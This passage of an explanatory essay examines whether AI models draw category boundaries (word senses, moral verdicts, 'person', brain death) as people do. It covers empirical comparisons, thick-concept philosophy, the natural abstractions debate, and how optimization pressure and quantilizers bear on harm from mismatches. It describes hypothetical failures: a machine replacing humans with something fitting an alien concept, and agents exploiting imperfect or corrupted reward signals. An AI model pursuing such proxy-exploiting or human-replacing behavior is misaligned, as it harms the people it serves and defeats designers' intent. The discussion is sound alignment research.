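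GPT-4, the most capable of the 15 models, was more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But the published counts imply that its verdicts would differ between two randomly chosen wordings 31% of the time. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed only 12% of their answers over a month, but they had easier items and saw the same wording both times. Nobody asked the 1,338 Americans whether they disagreed that a customer was not covered, and some would surely have made mistakes on that wording too.

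GPT-4 also came closest to the human verdicts. It matched the majority 83% of the time, after the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its probabilities. Always siding with the customer would have matched 61% of the time. GPT-4 made some of its errors on disputes that people found fairly clear. In one, a policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and a sculptor's cracked bathtub leaks paint through the floor. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4 was nearly certain it did.

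Most of these models were small or had received little training beyond text prediction, so the results are a poor guide to today's best systems. They do show that many of the models had no stable boundary to compare with ours. That fault is easy to confuse with having a different boundary, but a model with a different boundary would misjudge the same disputes however we asked about them.

### Word senses that experts dispute

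*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models and measured how much experts agree on the hardest items. The task is to read a sentence and choose which of a word's dictionary senses the writer meant. "Study", for instance, can mean investigating something or the resulting report. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each chose correctly on about 95% of 4,861 items.

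On 307 hard items, the same models scored only 65% to 68%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 66% of them right, which implies about 98% on the other items. Taken alone, these figures seem to confirm that machines match people on clear cases and differ from them on borderline ones.

But the experts disagreed with each other too. Three professional lexicographers independently labeled 363 difficult items, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them. For example, they disagreed about whether "say" in a news report meant speaking aloud or merely stating an opinion, which was impossible to tell from the sentence. The researchers removed the items without a majority answer, leaving 307. On these, average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 between two lexicographers and 0.55 between a lexicographer and a model, a small but statistically reliable difference.

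It disappeared when Philippov and colleagues merged senses that dictionaries seldom need to separate. Agreement rose to a kappa of about 0.81, both among the lexicographers and between lexicographers and models, and the models' accuracy on the hard items rose to about 87%. Because merging any senses will raise agreement, they also merged senses at random, in groups of the same sizes. This raised accuracy only about half as much, so the models and the experts seem to have trouble with many of the same distinctions.

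The lexicographers saw an item only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 had rejected its existing label, and the scoring excluded items on which no two experts agreed, so the hard items are not a random sample of borderline cases. Merging is also less helpful for value-laden categories. Combining the spoken and written senses of "say" loses almost nothing, but a hospital needs to distinguish "dead" from "comatose".

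### Moral dilemmas

In an early survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear moral choices and 680 ambiguous ones. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. People had given 51,776 verdicts on these posts, an average of 32 each. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on each post as people had given. For each post, they then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that called the behavior acceptable. If 70% of people and 95% of a model's answers called it acceptable, the gap was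 0.25.

The gap was small when nearly all people agreed and grew steadily as people became more divided. For dilemmas that split people almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for a panel that combined several companies' models. On questions that divided people, the models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

Part of this growth is automatic. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of people who hold the majority view, so its gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when only 55% do. Chance also adds slightly to the growth. A model that imitated people perfectly would still show a gap of about 0.04 at 95% agreement and about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma, because two random samples of 32 verdicts seldom match exactly.

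So the increase is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. On dilemmas with 50% to 60% agreement, a model that always sided with the majority would have a gap between 0.4 and 0.5. The real models did somewhat better than that, but much worse than a perfect imitator. When people split evenly, a gap of 0.32 means a model gives one of the two verdicts 82% of the time.

The overall averages look worse when compared with another simple baseline. The dilemmas were spread evenly from complete division to complete agreement, so a model that ignored their content and answered "acceptable" half the time would have had an average gap of about 0.25. OpenAI's models averaged 0.23 to 0.25, the panel 0.22, and the other models 0.29 to 0.34. The real models did better than this baseline on the clear dilemmas but worse on the divided ones.

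The models may not be to blame for all of this disagreement. Russo and colleagues had another model retell each story so that the models being tested wouldn't recognize posts from their training data. As a result, people and models judged different texts, and a retelling that leaves out a rude remark could easily change the verdict. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025.

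People's explanations drew on a wider range of values than the models' did. The ten most common made up 35% of the values people mentioned and 82% of those the models mentioned. When the researchers told a model which values to weigh, choosing them at random in proportion to how often people had raised them on similar topics, the average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08. Splitting the verdicts evenly would have left a gap of about 0.25, so it cannot explain the improvement. The models seem to have been able to reach the minority verdicts but seldom did so without prompting.

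### The same verdict for different reasons

Two people who agree that an action is wrong may disagree about why, and so might judge the next case differently. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, using 500 short moral questions. Seven models and three people from a pool of five answered each question. For three of the five types of question, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

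The strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time. People agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to match a majority than to match one other person. The 88.1% figure implies that a fourth person from the same group would have matched the majority between 88% and 93% of the time, which puts the models at the bottom of the human range. The lower figure applies if the disagreements were concentrated in a few evenly split questions, and the higher one if they were spread thinly over all of them.

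The models agreed with people less on reasons than on verdicts. In one example, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and says they don't need to, because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

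People do not agree much with each other about reasons either. The table compares agreement between people and models with agreement among people, for the reasons in Machidon and colleagues' study and for the disputed word senses. Where respondents could choose several principles as reasons, the score is the number of principles both respondents chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. The figures are comparable only within a row.

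| What they judged | Measure | People with people | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses, as the dictionary divides them | kappa | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Word senses, after merging | kappa | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Principles behind everyday moral verdicts | overlap | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind verdicts on excuses | overlap | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse, if anything | same answer | 63% | 54% |
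| Reason for a verdict about fairness | same answer | 73% | 65% |

In all but one row, the models agree with people slightly less than people agree with each other. Some of the gap in agreement on reasons may come from the four smaller models, whose answers are included in those averages. The reason a model gives when asked may also have had little to do with how it reached its verdict.

Some individual questions showed sharper conflicts than the averages suggest. One concerned a seller who says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but none of the three strongest models did. The question is minor, and three people from similar Central European backgrounds don't represent people in general. But the case wasn't borderline for them, so a designer who assumed that models go wrong only where people disagree would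 not have thought to check it.

### Models compared with one another

A designer's choice of model would matter less if all capable models drew their boundaries in the same place. They do tend to agree on simple questions. In the study of moral reasons, the three strongest models agreed with each other's verdicts 91% of the time, more often than the human annotators agreed with each other.

Language models differ when two values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model must favor one value over another. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph that guarantees, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. A model can do as the manager asks or protect the board from a claim that may be false. Twelve models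 from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value.

At least two of the twelve models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and answers diverged widely across most of the models in more than 70,000. OpenAI publishes a long document describing how its models should behave, yet more than 26,000 distinct requests sharply divided five of its models. When three models judged whether the answers complied with that document, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Some of their disagreements were over what the document's words meant, so borderline cases now arose in interpreting the written principles.

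Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. They also did not ask people the same questions, and people might have disagreed just as much. But given their results, we cannot rely on ordinary tests to choose between models, because two models that both pass could still favor different values when those values conflict.

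### Which parts of the claim hold

The best current models match people on most clear cases, at least when asked a direct question in ordinary words. The exceptions are rare, and surveys designed to find disagreement among people will miss them. Researchers discovered two of these exceptions, the paint in the bathtub and the seller's recommendation, only because they had included questions that people found fairly easy.

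Models also match people less well on borderline cases, but most of that is because people disagree with each other on these cases, so anyone added to the group would disagree with some of them. The extra disagreement specific to models looks modest for word senses and moral reasons. It looks larger for verdicts on dilemmas that divide people, but that evidence is older and the comparison is less clean.

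The experiments give stronger support to a separate concern about uniformity than to the original claim. Models name the same tree when asked for one, give the same verdict on dilemmas that divide people, and cite a narrower set of values than people do. When one person gives a one-sided answer to an open question, someone else will give the other answer. But if all the hospitals in a country used models with the same default, the minority's answer could disappear from practice without anyone deciding against it.

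### Brain death and other untested cases

No one seems to have published an experiment in which models and the public classify the same brain-dead patients. The closest study is probably *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness* (Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita, 2025). They wrote 57 questions that a relative might ask about a patient who remains unresponsive or barely conscious, put them to two versions of ChatGPT in English and Italian, and had two reviewers rate the answers. Accurate answers to such questions need not show which patients a model would protect.

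*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) offers a little evidence about a related medical choice, in which patients need a kidney and one of them has a harmful habit. Models and people did not differ significantly over whether that patient was responsible for the habit. Both also judged whether the patient was at fault for being deprived of the kidney, a question much closer to a decision about treatment. Models that reason before answering stayed close to people on this question too, but it was also the question on which they differed most from models that don't reason first.

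Researchers could easily test whether a model classifies brain death as people do, because the Ohio survey already provides human answers for a brain-dead, a comatose and a vegetative patient. They could describe the same three patients to a model many times, in different wordings, and compare how often the model and the respondents classified each one as dead. They would have to separate the model's own classification from its knowledge of the law, since any model trained on a wide range of text can state that brain-dead patients are legally dead throughout the United States.

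One way to do that is to give the model a task that depends on the category without asking about it. Researchers could have the model run a simulated ward during an oxygen shortage, tell it to keep every living patient supplied, and watch how it treats a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. People should do the same task, because their actions do not always follow from their classifications either, as the Ohio respondents' answers about organ donation showed.

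To compare people and models on cases that nobody has considered, researchers would have to invent the cases, collect people's answers and test the models before publishing anything. Once the answers are public, later models will train on them, and a match will no longer show whether a model extended the category as people do or repeated answers from its training data.

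## Can a machine learn where we draw a boundary without sharing the values behind it?

Philosophers have debated this question about a human outsider rather than a machine. Calling an act cruel or courageous both describes and evaluates it. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such concepts thick and contrast them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which describe much less.

In 1981 John McDowell asked whether someone could learn where a community applies a thick concept, such as cruelty, without trying to understand why its members care. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, compares this outsider to an extremely disengaged anthropologist. The anthropologist notes which acts people call cruel and looks for a feature that all those acts share and that can be described without evaluating them. Such a feature would let the anthropologist predict which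 new acts the community will call cruel, but McDowell doubted that one always exists.

If the anthropologist takes "cruel" to mean "causes pain", the definition wrongly includes a doctor who sets a climber's broken leg on a mountainside without anesthetic. It also misses the cruelty of children who invite a lonely classmate to a party that does not exist, since they cause no physical pain. Changing the definition to "causes unnecessary suffering" would require the anthropologist to decide what is worth suffering for, and a view about that is part of the outlook the anthropologist hoped to do without.

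The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lays out the argument in two premises. The first is that if a thick concept divides into an evaluation and a neutral description that covers exactly the acts the concept applies to, an outsider could learn where it applies from the description alone. The second is that no outsider could do this, so the concept does not divide in this way.

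McDowell thought an outsider had to understand a community's outlook to apply its word correctly, but did not have to share its admiration or disapproval. Williams likewise thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people will use a concept without holding their values, as long as the observer could imagine its point. For example, an atheist historian can tell which remarks a medieval bishop would have called blasphemous. Blomberg complains that nobody has explained what this imagining involves, if it is neither accepting the evaluation nor finding a neutral description that picks out the same cases. Without an explanation, designers would not know what to look for in a machine.

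### Description plus attitude

R. M. Hare held that thick concepts divide into a neutral description and an evaluation. On his view, calling someone kind means attributing certain neutral qualities to them and approving of them for those qualities. Someone who does not value kindness can still notice which qualities other people value, and predict that they will also call a person with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg replies that Hare has assumed what he needed to prove, that the qualities have a neutral description. Hare also argues as if McDowell required the outsider to share the community's values. Blomberg sees a clash of intuitions here but puts the burden of proof on Hare, who needs every thick concept to divide, while a single exception is enough for McDowell.

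Other philosophers give up some of Hare's claim. Simon Blackburn accepts that "funny" may have no neutral pattern behind it but thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do. Stephan Burton suggests that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This meaning leaves open which instances are bad. For example, it may not be selfish to put your own benefit ahead of the same benefit for each of two other people, but it may be selfish to put it ahead of the same benefit for each of seven. If Burton is right, the concept can be divided into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but someone who knows only the descriptive part still can't find the concept's boundary. His reply to McDowell could therefore be correct about meaning without helping a designer who needs a machine to find that boundary.

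Jonathan Dancy responded in 1998 that neural networks, and theories of concepts based on typical members, show how a learner could master a concept even if its instances have no neutral feature in common. A network can learn a pattern without anyone stating it.

A language model is also better placed than McDowell's outsider because it learns from text in which people explain why an act was cruel, make excuses for it and argue over the word. The best models agree with most people's verdicts on everyday moral questions, so they have learned either some neutral pattern or something about the outlook behind the verdicts. We can't tell which from scores on familiar questions. A model that had learned only the pattern would misjudge acts unlike any in its training text, whereas someone who understood the outlook would have reasons to guide their judgment.

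### Which concepts would a machine share with us?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar dispute about "natural abstractions", concepts that many different learners should form because the structure of the world makes them useful. One of these researchers, John Wentworth, observes that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. To predict how a tank of gas will affect the room around it, we need its temperature and pressure, not the position of each molecule. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are compact summaries like these, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

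Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guessed that disagreement over this hypothesis accounts for most of the difference between his expectations and Yudkowsky's. If it is true, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the terms a powerful machine uses. If it fails badly, a machine whose goal is to keep humans around will have an alien conception of "humans" and will replace us with something that fits it and needs fewer resources. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

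Yudkowsky replied a day later that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside a machine, since the concept of an electron is purely predictive. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts whose boundary depends on the thinker's own internals. His example of the last kind was "easy to understand", since nothing in the environment is easy in itself. A machine that has no such thing as effort might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart in a machine anyway. But he thought that human values also depend heavily on our internals, and that most people don't notice because they treat the boundary as part of the world.

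One commenter pointed out that this is milder than Yudkowsky's position in 2022, when he called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". It is also more precise than his 2008 argument about unnatural categories, because it predicts that machines and people will agree about "neuron" and "heartbeat" but differ about "person" and "harm".

Wentworth answered a year and a half later, in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agreed that a machine will not use "easy to understand" as we do. A student uses it to decide what to read next, whereas a machine might form the concept "easy for a human to understand" because it helps to predict humans. Wentworth thought designers could still use such a concept if they did not expect the machine to care about it automatically. He added that the first jobs he would give a powerful machine are closer to engineering and should need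 few concepts of this sort. One of his examples, running uploaded human minds, seems poor because the machine would need some rule about when it may pause, copy or delete an upload.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that learners with similar data and tasks tend to form similar concepts, but that a change in their design or training can end the resemblance. It compares this to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both needed to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a very different shape. The paper's main evidence comes from image classifiers, which recognize an apple in ordinary photographs as reliably as people do but can label it a toaster after a change that people barely notice. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once.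 To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognize, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make the classifier label it a dinosaur.

The two kinds of classifier gave similar answers about ordinary photographs, but only one had a boundary close to ours. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's worry that agreement on ordinary cases may not extend to borderline ones, and also suggests that better training can extend it. Nobody has done the same experiment with "good" or "person". Broader comparisons of models' internals don't settle the question either. Researchers at MIT suggested that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, but EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study that found a more complex pattern and casts doubt on what the similarity scores mean.

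### Does predicting people require representing their values?

One commenter on Wentworth's post accepted that human values depend on human internals, but noted that human behavior does too. A machine that operates among people has to predict their behavior. Treating people as pursuing goals is a way to do this with little computation, so an efficient predictor should represent those goals fairly explicitly. It may even represent values that people struggle to put into words, because knowing those values would help it predict where people will go wrong in expressing them, just as knowing the right answer to a math problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The commenter did not think this would make the machine's own values resemble ours.

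Another commenter objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they profess. The reply was that a good predictor will represent both, since people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. This seems right about prediction, but designers still have to choose which set of values an instruction refers to.

One commenter listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that do not depend on the thinker's internals. Another disagreed because, after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while this second commenter would say that they had. People weigh religion, law and tradition differently, and the facts about the couple do not determine how to weigh them.

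A machine can deal with this by treating who is speaking as one more fact. It can learn both "married according to the Catholic Church" and "married under state law" without having its own view of marriage, just as a person could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand. An outsider can therefore learn concepts that depend on someone else's mind. But "married" now stands for several concepts, so a machine told to pay a pension to a dead woman's husband needs to know whose standard applies.

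### Prediction, categories and motives

A machine could relate to our category of persons in three separate ways. It could predict which things people will call persons. It could use a category with the same boundary as ours in its own planning. And it could be motivated by the category, so that whether something is a person changes what the machine chooses to do. People who disagree about whether machines will "understand" our values often have different ones of these in mind.

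People can often predict how others will judge something without sharing the values behind the judgment. A fraudster may know exactly what a victim will find trustworthy and have no interest in deserving the trust. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar point about moral concepts, observing that humans have concepts of both complete selfishness and complete altruism though we are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. We use our concepts to sort things, but our instincts determine what we are motivated to do.

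It is harder to see how a machine could predict our verdicts without having our categories. Wentworth imagines a machine that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by simulating the examiner and working out which answers would earn a high score, without ever thinking about the subject as a human would. A commenter asked why this should matter if the machine does as well as one that shares our concepts. If told to improve a company in a way its owners would accept, the machine could correctly predict what a person would count as "the company".

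Wentworth replied that the machine's goal is also defined in its own terms. The machine may do very well by its own notions of "company" and "accept", which may differ from ours in unfamiliar situations. The commenter's suggestion still works if designers can make the machine consult its prediction of the human verdict whenever it applies the word. The prediction then gives it a category with our boundary, at least wherever there is a verdict to predict.

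Getting the machine to act on that category is a further problem. Yudkowsky suspected that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this problem, because he doubts that current training methods can reliably direct a machine at any target, even one it represents well. Wentworth shares this doubt and hopes instead for techniques that would find the right concept inside a machine and make it the target of the machine's search. McDowell's distinction between understanding and endorsement helps explain why they treat this as a separate problem. An observer could fully understand why people condemn cruelty and still be indifferent to it.

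### When there is no verdict to predict

Another exchange under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is about what happens when a machine has learned to predict people's verdicts and those people are no longer there. Suppose designers train the quantum machine to match a philosopher's moral opinions. It might succeed by modelling what the philosopher believes, or by predicting the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher stands. Both methods give the same answers throughout training. After the philosopher leaves, the first method still produces moral opinions, but the second produces a description of an empty room.

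A skeptic in the exchange answered that engineers routinely test models on data held back from training, and that a person could always be present. The skeptic added that learning from human language should favor human-like concepts because they are a simple way to predict what people write. This last point is a good one, since a machine that tracked sound waves instead of beliefs would be an odd product of training on books. But testing on held-back data would not expose such a machine, because those data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. A test also cannot include the verdict that an absent person would have given.

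Even a machine with an excellent model of human beliefs would have difficulty deciding whether deleting an upload is murder. Suppose it simulates a panel of people and asks them. Their answer may depend on who is on the panel, what they have read, how long they talk and whether any of them has ever met an upload. The machine has to choose all of these conditions, and past human verdicts don't settle how. Unless every sensible choice leads to the same answer, "what people would say" does not yet pick out one boundary, however accurately the machine predicts each panel's answer.

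In borderline cases, understanding the outlook behind a concept helps more than knowing past verdicts. Someone who knows why people object to killing can ask which of those reasons apply to an uploaded mind. But people who understand the reasons equally well may still weigh them differently, so a machine with the same understanding could reach a conclusion many of us would reject.

### Letting samples fix the boundary

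Designers could try to avoid verdicts altogether by pointing to samples. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could point to rivers and rain and use "water" for whatever had the same underlying nature, which turned out to be H₂O. A clear liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if people in 1700 would have called it that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an evaluative concept might match some neutral description in the same way, through a connection that people can discover only by investigation, not from the word's meaning.

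For "person", this method has an advantage over copying verdicts. Slaveholders who pointed only at one another as examples of persons would still have picked out a nature that the people they enslaved shared. A machine that looked for that nature could have corrected the slaveholders' mistake.

However, samples can share more than one nature. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and people went on using the word for both. Designers might use commuters and hospital patients as samples of living people, and these are all living human organisms with human minds. Corpses, statues and dogs have neither nature, so using them as examples of what to exclude doesn't separate the two. A brain-dead patient whose body still functions is arguably a living human organism without a human mind, and a conscious upload would have a human mind without being a living organism. More ordinary samples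 would not help, because ordinary people have both natures.

*What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* acknowledges that several natural abstractions may correspond to one human concept. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests ranking the candidates by how strongly learning systems favor each one, with each system weighted according to how efficiently it learns. The top candidate should then be the one that AI systems use. This ranking could help designers predict what a machine will take "person" to mean, but it gives them no reason to want that meaning. Living organisms may be easier to detect than minds and more useful for prediction, but many people would still want the machine to protect the mind.

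The designers could tell the machine more specifically to protect anything that resembles the samples in the way that makes killing them wrong. If there is only one such way, this would settle the choice between the organism and the mind. But the machine would have to work out why killing people is wrong, which is the kind of question the designers meant to avoid by pointing at samples.

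## How much agreement is enough?

Researchers who have asked how much agreement is enough have not given designers a target to test against, such as 99% agreement with people. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests aiming for machines that people can talk to as effectively as they talk to one another. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) aims for as much agreement as the task requires. In its example, someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old is thinking of bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colors and cartoons. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the person can ask for another poster. A task requires more agreement when a mistake can't be corrected afterward, such as switching off the wrong patient's ventilator.

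### Frequency, disagreement and stakes

The harm to expect from a mismatch depends on how often each case arises, whether the categories disagree about it, and what is at stake:

expected harm = Σ p(x) · d(x) · s(x)

The sum runs over all possible cases. Here p(x) is the probability of case x, d(x) is 1 if the machine and people classify it differently and 0 if they agree, and s(x) is the harm a wrong classification would do.

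Suppose two machines each check 10,000 hospital records a year to see which patients are alive. The first wrongly lists 200 dead patients as living. Each of these mistakes sends a nurse on a wasted visit, which we count as one unit of harm. The second makes only one mistake, but it lists a living patient as dead, which we count as 10,000 units. The second machine agrees with the staff more often, 99.99% of the time compared with 98%, but does 50 times as much harm.

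The formula compares the machine's verdict with a human's. For a brain-dead patient, d(x) depends on which person's verdict we use, and s(x) probably does too, since someone who thinks the patient is alive will see far more harm in switching off the ventilator.

### When a machine changes which cases arise

A test on ordinary cases measures disagreement for the mix of cases in the test. A machine that acts on the world can change the mix. Let *e* be the probability that an ordinary case falls in the disagreement region, the set of cases that the two categories classify differently. Suppose the machine's actions make no case more than *k* times as frequent as before. If P(x) is the old probability of a case and Q(x) the new one, then Q(x) ≤ k · P(x), and adding up over the disagreement region gives

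new rate of disagreement = Σ Q(x) ≤ k · Σ P(x) = k · e

Expected harm also rises by at most a factor of *k* if the stakes in each case stay the same. If the categories disagree on 0.1% of ordinary cases and *k* is 10, they will disagree on at most 1% of the new ones. If *k* is 1,000, the limit is 100%.

Designers can estimate *e* by testing, but they need many more tests when *k* is large. If a machine makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen tests, they can be about 95% confident that *e* is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that disagreement will stay below 1% when *k* is 1,000, they need to show that *e* is below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 tests without a mistake.

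No amount of testing on ordinary cases will help with a case that never occurs among them. Its old probability is zero, so if it starts to occur, its probability has grown by more than any factor *k*. Molecular paperclips and uploads are like this today, as patients with a beating heart and a dead brain were before hospitals had ventilators.

### Choosing 100 options from a million

Suppose a machine searches a million compounds for painkillers and scores each one by how much it reduces patients' complaints of pain. People and the machine classify 99.99% of the compounds the same way. The other 100 leave patients conscious and in pain but unable to speak, so the machine counts them as painkillers and people don't.

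If the machine picked 100 compounds at random, the chance of including any of the exceptions would be about 1%. But the 100 exceptions get the highest scores, because patients who cannot speak never complain, whereas some patients given a real painkiller still do. If the machine takes its top 100, every choice is therefore wrong. Each exception is then 10,000 times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, and 10,000 times 0.01% is 100%, the maximum under the frequency bound. An inspector who had first tested 1,000 compounds at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

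This is the worst case. If the exceptions scored no differently from the other compounds, the top 100 would contain one of them only about 1% of the time. So the result depends on whether the machine's mistakes tend to get high scores.

### Why the highest scores tend to be mistakes

An option can score highly because it is good or because the machine overrates it, and the highest scores usually reflect both. Overrating is also likely to be more extreme for unusual options, because training keeps the scores of familiar cases close to those people would give but doesn't limit the score of a case unlike any of the examples.

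Stricter selection can raise the share of mistakes even if the machine's category stays the same and mistaken options don't score higher on average. Suppose the scores of the 999,900 ordinary compounds follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 100 exceptions also average 0, but have a standard deviation of 3. Among compounds that score above 3, we should expect about 1,350 ordinary ones and 16 exceptions, so just over 1% are mistakes. Above 4, we should expect about 32 ordinary compounds and 9 exceptions, so 22% are mistakes. Above 5, the share is 94%.

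The same effect, known as Goodhart's law, occurs when people reward one another by imperfect measures. A commenter on Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of schools that pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Better teachers usually get better scores, but so do teachers who drill their students for the test, and paying more for each extra point encourages everyone to drill. The commenter suggests paying the same bonus to everyone above a pass mark, so that good teachers who care about teaching could expect to pass without drilling. Someone points out in reply that this might not be enough, because all the teachers could still exploit the test as much as they can.

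### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the "quantilizer", a design proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that limits how strongly a machine selects for high scores. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before the machine tries to score well, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. The machine ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

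A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the frequency bound applies with *k* = 1/*q*. A machine that picks from its top 10% can do at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from its top 1% can do at most a hundred times. Taylor proved that this bound holds even when we don't know which options are harmful, and that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

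The table applies this to the painkillers, with every compound equally likely in the base distribution. The last column gives the chance of picking the best real painkiller, which ranks 101st because all the exceptions score higher.

| The machine picks one compound at random from | Compounds | Chance that the pick is an exception | Chance of the best real painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of them | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
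| the top 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| the top 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| the top 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| the top 0.01% | 100 | 100% | none |

Picking from the top 1% cuts the chance of a disastrous choice from 100% to 1%. How much this gives up depends on how much better the best option is than the rest of the top 1%. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top 1% average 99.5, so the quantilizer loses almost nothing. But if one compound is far better than all the others, the quantilizer will almost certainly miss it. MIRI accepts that a quantilizer will reduce the benefits of extraordinary strategies as well as the risks.

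The strength of the guarantee also depends on the base distribution. MIRI's example is a machine meant to reduce cancer, which could succeed by giving people another fatal disease first. Doctors practically never do that, so a base distribution modeled on doctors makes it very unlikely. A distribution that treated every physically possible action as equally likely would offer much less protection, because it wouldn't reflect ordinary human caution.

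### How small should the fraction be?

Carey treats the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that the designers left out. The hidden part can be negative, but Carey assumes that its average over the base distribution is not too bad. Designers may forget to mention many possible failures, but they should at least remember the ones they often commit themselves. If *h* is the average hidden harm of the base distribution and the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

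average score of the top fraction q − h / q

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that the top fraction *q* averages 100 − 50*q*, and suppose *h* is 0.02. The guarantee is highest when *q* is 2%, at 100 − 1 − 1 = 98. Copying the base distribution guarantees just under 50. Picking from the top 0.01% guarantees only about −100, because hidden harm could reach 200. If *h* were 2, the best fraction would be 20% and the guarantee would fall to 80. So the right amount of selection depends on how much hidden harm ordinary behavior does, which designers will find hard to measure.

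If the machine can only do a limited amount of damage, choosing the single highest-scoring action may be better than quantilizing. But a quantilizer offers no guarantee if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. For example, if half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000, the average is zero and the base distribution looks safe, but the top-scoring half might consist entirely of harmful actions. In that case, only copying the base distribution is safe. Carey thinks that very general tasks are like this, because an ordinary action can have enormous long-run effects, and considers it an open question whether any important task is suitable for a quantilizer.

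Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a machine makes ten choices, each from its top 10%. If each choice causes harm separately, the total harm is still at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. But if the harm comes from one particular combination of the ten choices, the machine can make that combination 10¹⁰ times as likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent that sometimes observes a false reward. The agent visits every available state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. It does well if many more states have a high reward than falsely appear to. For example, if 10,000 states really have a high reward and 100 only appear to, the agent picks one of the 100 about 1% of the time. An agent that picked the state with the highest observed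 reward could choose one of the 100 every time.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers more as a tool for thinking about the problem than as a design anyone could build. They still show that the safe level of disagreement depends on how the machine chooses as well as on the categories. With the same 99.99% agreement, the failure rate can be 1% or 100%.

### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

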